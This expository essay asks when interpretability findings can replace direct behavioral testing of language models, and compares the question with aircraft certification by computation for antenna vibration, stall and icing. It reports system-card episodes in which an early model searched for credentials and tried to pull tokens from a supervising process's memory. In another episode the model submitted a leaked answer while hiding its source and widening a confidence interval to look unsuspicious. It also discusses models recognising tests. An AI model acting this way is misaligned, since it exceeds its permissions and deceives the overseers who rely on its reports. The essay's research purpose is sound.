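# Which AI behaviors interpretability can predict, and which must still be tested directly

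## What interpretability claims to predict, and the tools it uses

Interpretability is the study of an AI model's internal computation to explain, predict or change its behavior. Direct evaluation is a simpler practice in which testers run the model on chosen inputs and record what it does. Developers of large language models now often publish both kinds of results in a system card, a long document released with the model.

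Suppose a developer reports that it searched a model's internals and found no sign of a dangerous behavior, such as taking passwords the user never offered. An assessor, who might be a regulator, a customer or the company's own safety team, must then decide whether that report justifies running fewer tests for the behavior. Aircraft regulators face a similar choice when a manufacturer offers a computation in place of a flight test, and they still rely heavily on physical tests for stall and icing. For language models, the answer depends on what the developer's tool measures and whether anyone has shown that the measurement predicts behavior.

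### What happens inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers using information from earlier tokens. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Anyone who has the model's weights can record them exactly, but working out what they mean is hard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that individual units in the network often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers cannot simply label each unit with one concept.

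An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that runs the model's text as commands and returns the results to it. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, describes an agent episode involving an early version of that model. The episode can illustrate all the main interpretability tools. A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a cryptographic signature, but the environment lacked the credentials for signing. The model reported this, and the user replied that the model had managed to sign before. The model then searched the filesystem for access tokens, read the source code that handled credentials, and finally tried to extract tokens from the live memory of the process supervising it.

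### The tools

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. To build one for this episode, a researcher would collect activations from sessions that contained unauthorized credential searches and from similar sessions that did not. Fitting the probe means finding weights *w* and a constant *b* such that the score *w·h + b* is high for the first group and low for the second, where *h* is the activation. Scoring a new session then takes very little computation. According to a 2026 guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a probe is biased toward the contexts its makers thought to include in the examples, and the model may represent one concept along several directions. A high score also shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

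Steering means adding or removing a direction in the activations to see how behavior changes. The researcher replaces *h* with *h + αv*, where *v* is the direction and *α* sets the strength, and lets the model continue. Anthropic steered the credential-hunt session with a direction its researchers had labeled "unsafe and risky code". They resampled the session at various strengths and counted how often the model kept searching.

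That direction came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features, each of which, researchers hope, has one meaning. The encoder maps an activation to a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the original from that list. Training penalizes poor reconstruction and rewards sparsity. People then name the features by looking at the texts that activate them most strongly. During the credential hunt, a feature for security risks and data leaks became active when the model first inspected the running processes, and grew stronger during the memory scan. There is some reason to doubt such names, since Barez and colleagues caution that many extracted features may play no causal role in the model.

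An attribution graph is a map of which internal features influenced an output. Researchers typically replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute built from features, run a prompt through it, and trace how strongly each active feature influenced later features and one chosen output token. The graph for the token that opened the memory scan might run from a feature for missing permissions, through one for trying another method, to the command itself. The credential hunt, however, took many commands. Most current methods explain a single token, and Barez and colleagues report that it is still difficult to summarize the computation behind a behavior that spans many tokens.

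An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained one on about a million examples, including questions about a model's system prompt (its standing instructions), yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the text before or after a given activation. To insert an activation *v* from the other model, they rescaled it to the length of the oracle's own activation *h* and added the two: *h′ = h + ‖h‖·v/‖v‖*. Someone investigating the credential hunt could insert activations from just before the memory scan and ask the oracle whether the assistant has permission for its next step.

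An activation oracle's answers need checking. On models trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it, Karvonen and colleagues' oracle recovered the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), a follow-up on the training recipe, describes how an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text, which anyone with the transcript could do without examining the model's internals.

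A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models. The verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a text description, and the reconstructor uses only that text to produce an estimate *ĥ* of the activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so training instead rewards descriptions that make the distance between *h* and *ĥ* small. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that an NLA uses ordinary English where an SAE uses a learned dictionary of features. In the credential hunt, the verbalizer produced phrases such as "a secret exfiltration mechanism". Running the verbalizer takes a lot of compute because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads.

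Good reconstruction doesn't prove that a description is accurate, because a description can contain enough clues to single out one activation among many and still misstate what the model is computing. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but plain linear probes did better at classifying the same activations. Anthropic also acknowledges that NLAs sometimes invent details of the context, and its researchers look for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims. The descriptions do, however, bring out information that is hard to get by simply asking the model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the open model Qwen3-8B could infer hidden attributes of a document, such as the native language of an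 essay's author. Under almost every phrasing of the question, the model answered more accurately from a handful of NLA descriptions than from the document itself.

### Describing, changing and forecasting

Researchers can use findings about a model's internals to describe what it represents, to change its behavior, or to forecast behavior that nobody has yet observed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring, modifying and predicting as separate goals of the field. It defines understanding a network as having knowledge of its mechanisms that lets someone predict its behavior, "even on arbitrary inputs", or achieve other practical goals such as better control. Because either is enough, a method can meet this definition without predicting anything.

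An assessor can replace a test only with a forecast. A test records what the model did under certain conditions. Reading activations requires running the model on the input in question, so a description always concerns a run that has already started. In the credential hunt, it concerned a session Anthropic already had on file. To replace a test, a finding has to support a claim about sessions nobody has run, for example, that the model will look for forbidden credentials in fewer than one in ten thousand coding tasks where it lacks a permission. Such a claim can turn out false, and a later section explains how to check it.

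The steering results show how much the three uses can differ. Anthropic found that amplifying the "unsafe and risky code" feature, which was active during the credential hunt, reduced the hunting. The model often stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and declined to go on. Someone who knew only that the feature was active during the hunt might have guessed that amplifying it would produce more hunting. Subtracting the feature also reduced the hunting, but in those runs the model never considered reading the process information and pursued the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misbehavior more frequent and strong amplification led to refusals. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the feature encodes both the risky action and its bad connotation, and that the connotation has the stronger effect at high strength.

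So a correct description did not establish even the direction of the effect. The steering experiment did, but only for one session, at the strengths the researchers tried, and in a model whose activations they had altered. It did not show how often the unaltered model would search for credentials in future sessions. Similarly, Barez and colleagues argue that causally confirming a mechanism does not by itself let engineers control the behavior reliably, and that an intervention that works on one model may fail on another.

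### Behavioral regimes

A forecast also needs a stated scope. A behavioral regime is a class of behavior and the conditions under which someone wants to predict it: the model, inputs, tools and task length. In one regime, a particular version of a model refuses in short English conversations to explain how to build a weapon. The same version working for eight hours with a browser and a command line is in a different regime, even if the forbidden subject is the same.

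The definition includes the conditions because they can change what the model does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, compare a language model answering questions about a hypothetical dilemma with the same model acting as an agent. In the questionnaire, the model reads a paragraph that states the dilemma and picks from a few options. As an agent, it must infer that there is a dilemma from a jumble of emails, chat messages and files, and its output executes as commands whose results shape the next input. Its internal processing also differs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and treat the size of the gap as an open empirical question. Their argument is still relevant to interpretability because a probe fitted to questionnaire answers has not been trained on activations from the model acting as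 an agent.

An analyzable regime is one in which validated predictions from internals may replace or reduce direct evaluation. Validation here means comparing predictions with measured outcomes that were not used to make them. Whether a regime qualifies is an empirical matter, and four kinds of behavior make it especially hard to establish:

- Rare behavior occurs so seldom that a test of ordinary size will probably miss it.
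- Adversarial behavior appears when a person searches for inputs that will trigger it, so the average over normal inputs is a poor guide.
- Strategic behavior depends on what the model represents about its situation, including whether someone is watching, so the test itself can alter the result.
- Long agentic behavior develops over many steps with tools, and each step changes what the model reads next.

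These kinds overlap. In another session in the Mythos Preview system card, an early version of the model had instructions not to read database records that held the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search query that returned the answer. The model submitted the leaked figure without disclosing its source, and it widened the confidence interval so that the figure would not look suspicious. The behavior was strategic, arose partway through an agentic session, and was rare. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. At that rate, ten thousand test sessions drawn from the same traffic would have had at most about a 1% chance of containing one.

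The internal readings from this session are relevant to the developer's claim to have found no sign of danger. Anthropic found no worrying features active when the model wrote the overly broad query, and concluded that the query was a genuine accident. Features for cheating and for holding privileged information became strongly active only after the answer appeared on the screen. The earlier reading was probably accurate for that moment, but it would have been a poor predictor of the rest of the session.

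### Why direct evaluation is the default

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young sort safety assessments by whether they examine internals or behavior, and by whether they concern capabilities (what a model can do) or propensities (what it tends to do). They set aside assessments of internals, arguing that "practically all useful assessments are behavioral" at present because internals are not understood well enough for a rigorous safety evaluation. They give no count of assessments to support this. Barez and colleagues, who have good reason to argue for interpretability, also call behavioral evaluation the default paradigm and describe mechanistic analysis as a resource-intensive complement to it.

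Neither paper assumes that direct evaluation, the default method, is sound. Barez and colleagues point out that test questions leak into training data, that a model can reach the right answers through shortcuts that fail elsewhere, and that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic acknowledged that its automated behavioral audits of Mythos Preview poorly imitated long sessions on network-connected computers, where the model's reckless actions occurred, and so did not clearly show how severe the problem could be.

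Direct evaluation still matters because it requires one fewer inference than interpretability. A tester who watches a model take a credential has observed the behavior and only has to argue that deployment will resemble the test. Someone who reads the model's activations has to argue that too, and also show that the reading predicts the behavior. Developers still revise their risk estimates in response to observed behavior. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing a series of incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

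## How aircraft certification decides when computation may replace a flight test

Testing is the default in aviation too. Before a new type of aircraft can carry airline passengers, its manufacturer must show a regulator that it meets a long list of requirements. For requirements about how the aircraft flies, the manufacturer usually does this by flying one and taking measurements. The US and European regulators, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), have both accepted computed results in place of some flights.

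Certification by analysis means showing that an aircraft meets a requirement by computation in place of some physical tests. One of its main tools is computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which numerically solves the equations of airflow around a body. In *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (2025), Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues describe the aim as a selective reduction in testing that would save time and money. They work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Boeing, Airbus and NASA, and some of these employers would gain directly from fewer test flights. But they acknowledge that certification still relies on physical testing, for minor modifications as well as for new designs.

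### Equivalent safety and predictive capability

A computation that replaces a flight test has to provide an equivalent level of safety, meaning it must be accurate enough that the resulting aircraft is as safe as one that had passed the test. American flight requirements contain a version of this standard. According to the FAA's *Performance and Handling Characteristics in Icing Conditions* (2014), an applicant can show compliance by testing an aircraft of the type or by calculation, but the calculations must be based on test results and be as accurate as those results.

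In 2021, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), a professional society, published more detailed guidance in R-154, a recommended practice for companies that want to use flight modeling to reduce flight testing. As Bekemeyer and colleagues summarize it, the applicant should show that the results are adequate for the particular requirement despite possible modeling errors, with as much confidence as flight testing alone would give. NASA's *A Guide for Aircraft Certification by Analysis*, also from 2021, includes a plan for developing uncertainty quantification, which estimates how wrong a computed result could be. Those methods are not yet developed enough for certification.

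The applicant needs predictive capability, which Bekemeyer and colleagues, following engineering standards, define as the use of a computational model to foretell the state of a physical system, including the relevant uncertainties, under conditions for which nobody has validated the model. The definition covers unvalidated conditions because the flights a company wants to skip are the ones for which it has no data, and engineers would not need to compute airflow they had already measured. Validation under other conditions gives an estimate of the model's error, and the engineer then has to argue that the estimate still holds under the new ones.

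That argument is hardest to make for model-form uncertainty, which arises when the equations in the software don't match the physics. A finer grid or a faster computer doesn't remove it. Suppose the software computes a load of 20 kilonewtons on a pin that holds an antenna to the fuselage, and the pin can bear 30. The reserve factor, which is strength divided by load and must be at least 1, is 1.5. If earlier comparisons with measurements suggest that the true load could be 20% above the computed one, the reserve factor could be as low as 1.25, and the pin is still strong enough. If the true load could be 60% higher, the reserve factor could drop to 0.94. The computed load is the same in both cases, so an assessor can't tell from it alone whether the design is safe.

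Bekemeyer and colleagues turned this into an exercise for the research community. Teams add an antenna to the Common Research Model, a public NASA airliner design, and compute the reserve factors of the antenna's mountings, with uncertainties. The organizers list 21 sources of uncertainty and ask teams to deal with ten. One arises when teams estimate a model's error on a simple flow, such as air passing over a bump, and apply that estimate to a bump on an aircraft. Another arises when they extrapolate the error to flight conditions for which there is no data.

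The organizers leave out unknown problems and rare events such as bird strikes. Designers usually account for these with safety factors, and simulating them may be impossible, so in a real certification the applicant might use physical tests instead. Yet bird strikes usually determine how strong an antenna's cover must be. The exercise also doesn't settle how much confidence is enough, because that requires agreement with the regulators. Teams are due to present their results in January 2027.

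### An antenna on a certified fuselage

The clearest example of computation replacing a flight test also involves an antenna. Operators often add a satellite antenna to the top of an already certified aircraft, under a streamlined cover called a radome. The radome in the exercise is about 3 meters long, 1.2 meters wide and 33 centimeters high. Air speeds up as it passes over the radome. When the aircraft flies close to the speed of sound, the faster air can form a shock, a thin region where the pressure jumps. The jump can make the flow separate from the surface, and the resulting unsteady air can shake the radome, the fuselage or the tail.

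The American rule on such vibration is section 25.251(b). As reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Vibration and buffeting*, it requires the manufacturer to show in flight that no part of the aircraft vibrates excessively at speeds up to the demonstrated diving speed, which is higher than airline pilots may normally fly. The aircraft in the exercise cruises at Mach 0.85, or 85% of the speed of sound. Its maximum operating Mach number is 0.89 and its dive Mach number is 0.96.

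Regulators have accepted CFD as part of the argument for adding an antenna, even though the rule, read literally, doesn't allow computation. The original aircraft has already passed the test in flight, so the applicant only needs to show that the antenna doesn't invalidate that result. Bekemeyer and colleagues note that companies have certified large antenna installations by analysis since the early 2000s, citing the Airbus A330-200 and the Boeing 737-8 as examples.

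EASA's *Vibration and Buffeting* (2024) sets out the European terms, and a draft Change 2 to the FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (AC 25-7D) contains nearly identical ones. The applicant first validates the software, which must be able to determine whether a shock is present, where and how strong it is, and how much of the flow has separated. The applicant compares the predicted pressures and shocks with measurements on a similar shape, in a similar place on a similar aircraft, at speeds up to the demonstrated diving speed. Both regulators prefer flight measurements but may accept suitable wind-tunnel data. They expect to agree on the test cases in advance, and they want evidence that the people running the software are competent to do so and to interpret the results.

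The applicant must also address the software's known weaknesses, including grid spacing, the turbulence model, and details missing from the digital aircraft, such as small gaps or the little fins called vortex generators. Once the regulator has accepted the validation, the applicant can analyze the modified aircraft. The analysis need not cover every flight condition, but the applicant must identify the critical ones and document how it found them.

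Both regulators also recognize that software can pass validation without being tested on the phenomena it may need to predict. If the new antenna produces no shock and no separated flow, software that cannot represent a shock would match the measurements as well as software that can. The applicant must therefore make a further comparison on a configuration where these phenomena occur. The same problem applies to a probe meant to detect unauthorized credential searches. If none of the sessions used to check it contained such a search, its low scores are no evidence that it would detect one.

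These conditions permit a much narrower extrapolation than the general definition of predictive capability does. Measurements already exist up to the diving speed for a similar antenna on a similar aircraft, and only this particular combination of antenna and aircraft has not been measured.

The two regulators give different amounts of credit for almost the same work. Under the EASA terms, an applicant whose validation and analysis both succeed can skip the flight to the diving speed and a lower-speed flight that checks for perceptible shaking. The FAA draft would let the applicant skip only the flight to the diving speed, and a crew should still fly the aircraft to its maximum operating speed and judge whether they feel any buffeting.

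In the draft, the FAA writes that flight testing used to be the only valid way to show the absence of excessive vibration at the diving speed, and that applicants may now use analysis to judge whether a modification undermines the original finding. Antenna approvals have relied on analysis for two decades, but the examples that Bekemeyer and colleagues cite were findings for individual aircraft, whereas the draft would put the method into general guidance. The guidance would not be binding, since it describes acceptable ways to show compliance and applicants may propose others.

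Change 2 is best treated as a proposal for now. The draft has placeholders for its dates, and it replaces pages issued in September 2025. The FAA's website lists *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes Including Change 1* (2018) as active. Change 2 is missing from the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment*, a list whose current deadlines fall in December 2026. This suggests that the FAA isn't taking comments on Change 2 now, but doesn't show whether the agency has adopted it.

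### Why stall is hard to compute

In the antenna case, the applicant mostly hopes to show that the new part causes no harmful flow separation. In a stall, separated flow covers much of the wing, and the computation has to predict that flow accurately.

As a pilot raises the nose, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, increases, and so does the lift. Air passing over the top of the wing speeds up near the front, then slows as the pressure rises toward the back. Friction has already slowed the air closest to the surface, and at a high enough angle, it doesn't have enough momentum to continue. It stops and reverses, the main flow separates from the surface, and the lift falls. Behind the point of separation, the air rolls up into eddies that keep changing as they grow and break away.

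The Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the motion of fluids, describe all of this. But computers are far from able to follow every eddy around an airliner, because the smallest eddies are a small fraction of a millimeter across and the aircraft is tens of meters long. Most engineers therefore compute an average flow. They write each component of the velocity as an average plus a fluctuation, *u = U + u′*, and average the equations over time. Terms with a single fluctuation disappear, but averages of products such as *u′v′* remain, and the averaged equations don't determine them. A turbulence model approximates these averages with a formula, which usually contains constants that researchers fitted to simpler flows.

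The formula often works well while the flow follows the surface. In a stall, the eddies can be as large as the separated region, and constants fitted to gentler flows may not suit them. If the software predicts that separation starts slightly too far back, it overestimates how much of the wing is still producing lift, and that error alters the computed flow over the rest of the wing. Small features such as brackets and gaps can determine where separation begins. Large-eddy simulation, which needs more computation, computes the larger eddies directly and models only the small ones, but for a whole aircraft it still needs approximations near the surface.

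The AIAA runs High-Lift Prediction Workshops partly to measure progress on this problem. Teams compute the flow around the same aircraft with its flaps extended and compare their results with wind-tunnel data. Agreement tends to be good at moderate angles of attack and worse near maximum lift, just before the stall. So a company could validate its software thoroughly for ordinary flight and still know little about how accurate the same software is in a stall, even with the same aircraft and equations.

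### Why icing is harder, and what regulators accept

Before engineers can predict how an iced wing stalls, they have to predict the ice. Ice forms when an aircraft flies through droplets that are still liquid below the freezing point. The software has to calculate which droplets hit the wing, how much water freezes where it lands, and how much runs back and freezes later. It uses these results to predict the shape and roughness of the ice, and then the airflow over it. As the ice grows, it changes the airflow and therefore where the next droplets land. Its roughness also slows the air near the surface, which makes the air separate from the wing sooner.

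Small errors in representing the ice can have large consequences. The FAA warns that even very small amounts of ice on the front edge of the tailplane, the horizontal wing at the back, can significantly reduce the angle at which it stalls. On some aircraft without powered controls, a stalled tailplane can push the control column forward with more force than the crew can resist. Water can also run back along the wing and freeze into a ridge behind the area protected from ice. Air separating behind this ridge can make the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, less effective or even reverse their effect.

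The FAA accepts several kinds of evidence that an aircraft complies with its icing rules: flight tests, wind-tunnel tests, engineering simulators, engineering analysis, and results from a closely related earlier aircraft. Manufacturers can use these alone or together, so they don't have to fly every test in real ice. Computation can contribute to several of them, for example by supplying the effects of ice that a simulator uses.

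One common approach is to attach artificial ice shapes to the aircraft and fly it in dry air. Test pilots can then examine stalls and handling with an agreed shape that doesn't melt or break off. The manufacturer also makes a smaller number of flights in natural icing to check that the shapes and the test results were realistic. If the aircraft is similar to an earlier model that was already tested in natural icing, the manufacturer may not need to repeat those flights. Flight tests are still usually necessary to find out what happens when the ice protection fails.

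Analysis also reduces how many combinations of weight, balance and ice shape the manufacturer has to fly. If flights with the clean aircraft clearly show which weight and balance are most critical, the manufacturer can fly only those with ice attached. An example test program from the FAA relies mainly on the ice an aircraft collects while circling before landing, on the assumption that this is the worst case. If another phase of flight produces worse ice, the manufacturer has to use that shape or an even more severe one.

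A manufacturer can also choose not to seek approval for some conditions. For example, aircraft under 60,000 pounds, and those with reversible flight controls, must meet extra rules about unusually large supercooled drops. If the manufacturer chooses not to certify such an aircraft for these drops at all, the aircraft must still have a way to alert the crew when it encounters them, and must fly well enough to escape. This lets the FAA refuse approval for a dangerous condition without assuming that pilots will always avoid it.

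### When the test itself is dangerous

Regulators sometimes choose analysis for reasons other than its accuracy. Bekemeyer and colleagues point out that it lets engineers investigate situations where testing would be impractical or impossible, and can reduce the number of high-risk flights. They note that the nuclear industry routinely certifies by analysis because its tests are so risky and expensive. Analysis also limits which flights are allowed. In its draft, the FAA advises against flying beyond the range for which structural tests and calculations are complete.

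The danger of a flight test can justify relying on a computation as the best evidence available, but it doesn't make the computation more accurate. Some AI behaviors are also too dangerous to test directly. For example, nobody would let a model damage a real hospital's records to find out whether it would. A developer can often simulate the hospital, but then has to show that the model's behavior in the simulation predicts its behavior outside it.

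### How far the credit extends

EASA accepts CFD for antenna vibration only for large aircraft with a large radome or antenna fairing on the fuselage, and for other external fairings case by case with the agency's agreement. In *CRD of Proposed Equivalent Safety Finding to CS 25.251(b)*, a set of replies to comments on an earlier version, EASA replaced the broader phrase "large antenna installation". It explained that it meant limited changes, located away from the surfaces that provide lift or control the aircraft. A similar fairing on a wing could disturb the airflow that produces lift.

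The American draft gives no such credit to a wholly new design, because there are no earlier flight results that computation could show still apply. The FAA expects the manufacturer to fly the aircraft at the demonstrated diving speed at several altitudes, as heavy as practicable, and to check for vibration with the speed brakes extended.

An antenna approved under one rule must still meet many others. Bekemeyer and colleagues list some of these, including rules on high-speed handling, structural strength, cabin pressure, fatigue, bird strikes and aeroelastic stability (avoiding dangerous interactions between airflow and a flexible structure). The rules also require different things of the software. For vibration, it must capture shocks and unsteady flow in detail, but for the loads in their exercise, the organizers consider a steady computation on a rigid radome sufficient. The equivalent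 for a language model would be accepting one probe as a predictor of one behavior in one behavioral regime, and checking the prediction again if the model or its tools changed.

### Where the comparison with language models fails

Aeronautical engineers start from the Navier–Stokes equations, which physicists have known since the nineteenth century. Much of the error in computational fluid dynamics (CFD) comes from approximating those equations, so engineers can list its sources and try to measure each one. Interpretability researchers have no comparable equations for behavior. They do know more in one respect, because anyone with a model's weights can reproduce its arithmetic almost exactly, and nobody can do that for the air around a wing. But reproducing the arithmetic means running the model, which is direct evaluation. Researchers lack a shorter way to predict behavior across many inputs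 from a model's internals. Probes and sparse autoencoders are fitted to examples, much as turbulence models are fitted to data, but they have no established equations like Navier–Stokes to constrain them.

A computation can spare a manufacturer an expensive flight, but running a language model once is usually cheap, so interpretability would save little by replacing a single run. It would be more useful where testers would need an impractical number of runs, as with very rare cover-ups.

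Engineers can also measure flight conditions, which shows them where their evidence ends. Bekemeyer and colleagues specify conditions by Mach number, altitude, load and sideslip, the angle at which air meets the aircraft from the side. An engineer with data up to Mach 0.89 who needs a prediction at 0.96 knows that the gap is 0.07, and can run another test in between. A small gap doesn't by itself make the prediction safe, because a shock can appear within a small change of speed.

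Prompts have no agreed coordinates of this kind. Adding a browser to an agent's tools might change its behavior slightly or completely, and researchers have no standard scale for telling which. They can measure the distance between two activations, but behavior need not change smoothly with that distance, as the reversals in Anthropic's steering experiments showed. Without coordinates, it is also hard to find a worst case that covers the rest. An engineer can argue that an aircraft that flies safely with severe ice will also fly safely with less, but no known prompt supports the same argument for a language model.

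Unlike an aircraft, a language model may recognize that it is being tested, even if it doesn't say so. This evaluation awareness affects the validation of interpretability methods as well as ordinary testing. If the model recognized every validation session as a test, a method could predict all the measured outcomes and still fail in deployment.

Language models also change too quickly for aviation's pace. EASA published a proposal on antenna vibration in 2016 and issued its current terms in 2024. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5.1 appeared five months apart. Aircraft manufacturers can reuse evidence from an earlier aircraft when its shape, operating conditions and handling are similar enough, although Bekemeyer and colleagues still regard the reuse of validation data between designs as an open problem. AI developers have no accepted list of similarities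 that would justify reusing evidence from an earlier model. They can't assume that a probe fitted to one model's activations will work on its successor, even if the two behave alike in conversation.

The standard of equivalence is harder to apply to language models. Bekemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that current aircraft certification contains many unquantified uncertainties, but they can point to decades of evidence that it produces safe aircraft. Flight tests are therefore a respectable benchmark for judging a computation. Behavioral tests of language models have no such record, and an interpretability method that only reproduced their results would also reproduce their mistakes.

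## How to turn an interpretability finding into a prediction that can fail

Aircraft regulators expect to agree on validation cases with the manufacturer in advance, so that both know what failure would look like. Interpretability findings are seldom stated that way. For example, it is hard to name an observation that would contradict "This feature represents security risks." A testable prediction would be "Deleting the word 'urgent' from the request will cut credential searches from half of sessions to under a tenth." It specifies a behavior, a condition and a number, and a tester can check it by running both versions of the request. Most of the work of validation is turning a description into such a prediction, and then finding out whether the model's internals had anything to do with the prediction coming true.

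### A ladder of evidence

Four kinds of evidence can support a finding. Each of them can fail in its own way.

| Evidence | Question | What would count against the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | Can someone tell from the activations whether the property is present? | The probe does little better than chance on new examples |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change the behavior? | The behavior stays the same or moves the wrong way |
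| Counterfactual prediction | Does the finding predict what a stated change to the input will do? | The change has a different effect from the one predicted |
| Frequency forecast | Does the finding predict how often the behavior occurs on unseen kinds of input? | The measured rate falls outside the forecast range |

They form a rough ladder, with the frequency forecast at the top because it is closest to what an assessor needs.

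An experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, shows how a finding can pass at the bottom of the ladder and then fail. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether the model could tell if a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half each differed from a valid one by one change of meaning, such as a negation. A linear probe on the model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even on logical structures it had not been fitted to. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

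The model accepted all 600 invalid conclusions, along with all the valid ones, although an assessor who saw only the probe result would have expected it to reject most of the invalid ones. When Villuri and colleagues added four worked examples to the prompt, accuracy rose from 50% to 82%, which the assessor couldn't have predicted from the probe's score either. The examples mainly shifted the point at which the model switches from YES to NO. The probe correctly showed that the activations contained the verdict, but the answer also depended on that switching point, which the probe didn't measure.

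### The case for causal evidence

In the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often make claims their evidence can't support. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions (association, intervention and counterfactual), in which evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next.

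They use refusal as their example. Suppose the activations at some layer differ between prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers. A researcher can then say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If altering those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can also say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the refusal.

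A correlation between activations and a behavior is weak evidence that the activations cause the behavior, because something earlier in the network could produce both. For example, an earlier layer might represent that a request mentions violence, which could affect both the activations under study and the refusal. Joshi and colleagues cite cases where a linear probe was accurate but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behavior. They also cite circuits (connected groups of components that carry out a task) whose removal suppressed a behavior on the test set, but which were brittle on different inputs.

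Claims at Pearl's counterfactual level describe what the model would have output on one particular run if an activation had been different. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. A counterfactual prediction about an edited prompt is much easier to check, because a tester can run the edited prompt many times and count how often the predicted output appears.

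### Uplift and the choice of baseline

A prediction can succeed without the internals having contributed anything. If a prompt says "reply only in capitals", anyone can predict the effect of deleting that line. Uplift is the gain in predictive accuracy from internals over a predictor that sees only the model's inputs and outputs:

*uplift = score(transcript + internals) − score(transcript alone)*

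The score can be accuracy or AUROC, as long as both predictors are tested on the same cases. Uplift is zero when the internals add no useful information beyond the transcript, and negative when using them makes the predictions worse.

A probe's gain depends heavily on the baseline. Villuri and colleagues' probe predicts whether a conclusion is valid, not how the model will behave, but the gain is calculated the same way. The probe's AUROC was about 0.46 higher than that of the model's own answers, which carried no information about validity. A simple measure of word overlap scored 0.76, which cuts the gain to about 0.2. The strongest baseline, at 0.89, was the difference between the scores the model gave to YES and NO before choosing. Anyone who can see the output probabilities can compute this difference. The probe beat it by only 0.076, and by 0.008 in an 8-billion-parameter model from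 the same family.

The YES score was too high on every question. Subtracting one constant, which Villuri and colleagues fitted on other logical structures, raised the small model's accuracy to 81%, so most of the knowledge that seemed hidden had already reached the output. They also looked at the more usual setting, in which a model writes a free-form answer and a probe predicts whether it is right. Ten features of the visible answer text did at least as well as the probes on new data.

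Even careful benchmark designs can omit a baseline that predicts from the transcript alone. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition in which entrants see a model solve an olympiad mathematics problem and must predict whether it will still succeed on most variants of that problem. This is a good counterfactual prediction task because the organizers can generate as many variants as they like. In trials with one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe reached 58% accuracy and a classifier using the model's internal confidence signals reached 69%, against 50% for guessing, with error margins of 7.5 and 10 points. The organizers state as an assumption that the model's visible behavior on the original problem will usually not be enough to make the prediction. None of the three baselines they list is a capable model that reads the solution and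 predicts the outcome, so the reported accuracies don't show how much interpretability adds to reading the solution.

### How the CHIVE study measured uplift

The most direct measurement of uplift on ordinary behavior is in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). All four researchers work at Anthropic or in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and all had helped develop the activation oracles they were testing. They built an automated pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which finds odd behavior in a model and edits the prompt to test what causes it.

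The pipeline first draws 30 responses to each prompt from the model being studied. About 91% of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, and the rest involve tools or system prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question to test whether a response shows the behavior, and this question stays fixed for the rest of the investigation. An agent then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. For each edit, it draws 30 new responses, and a separate model answers the fixed question for each one. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the pipeline discards the weaker investigations.

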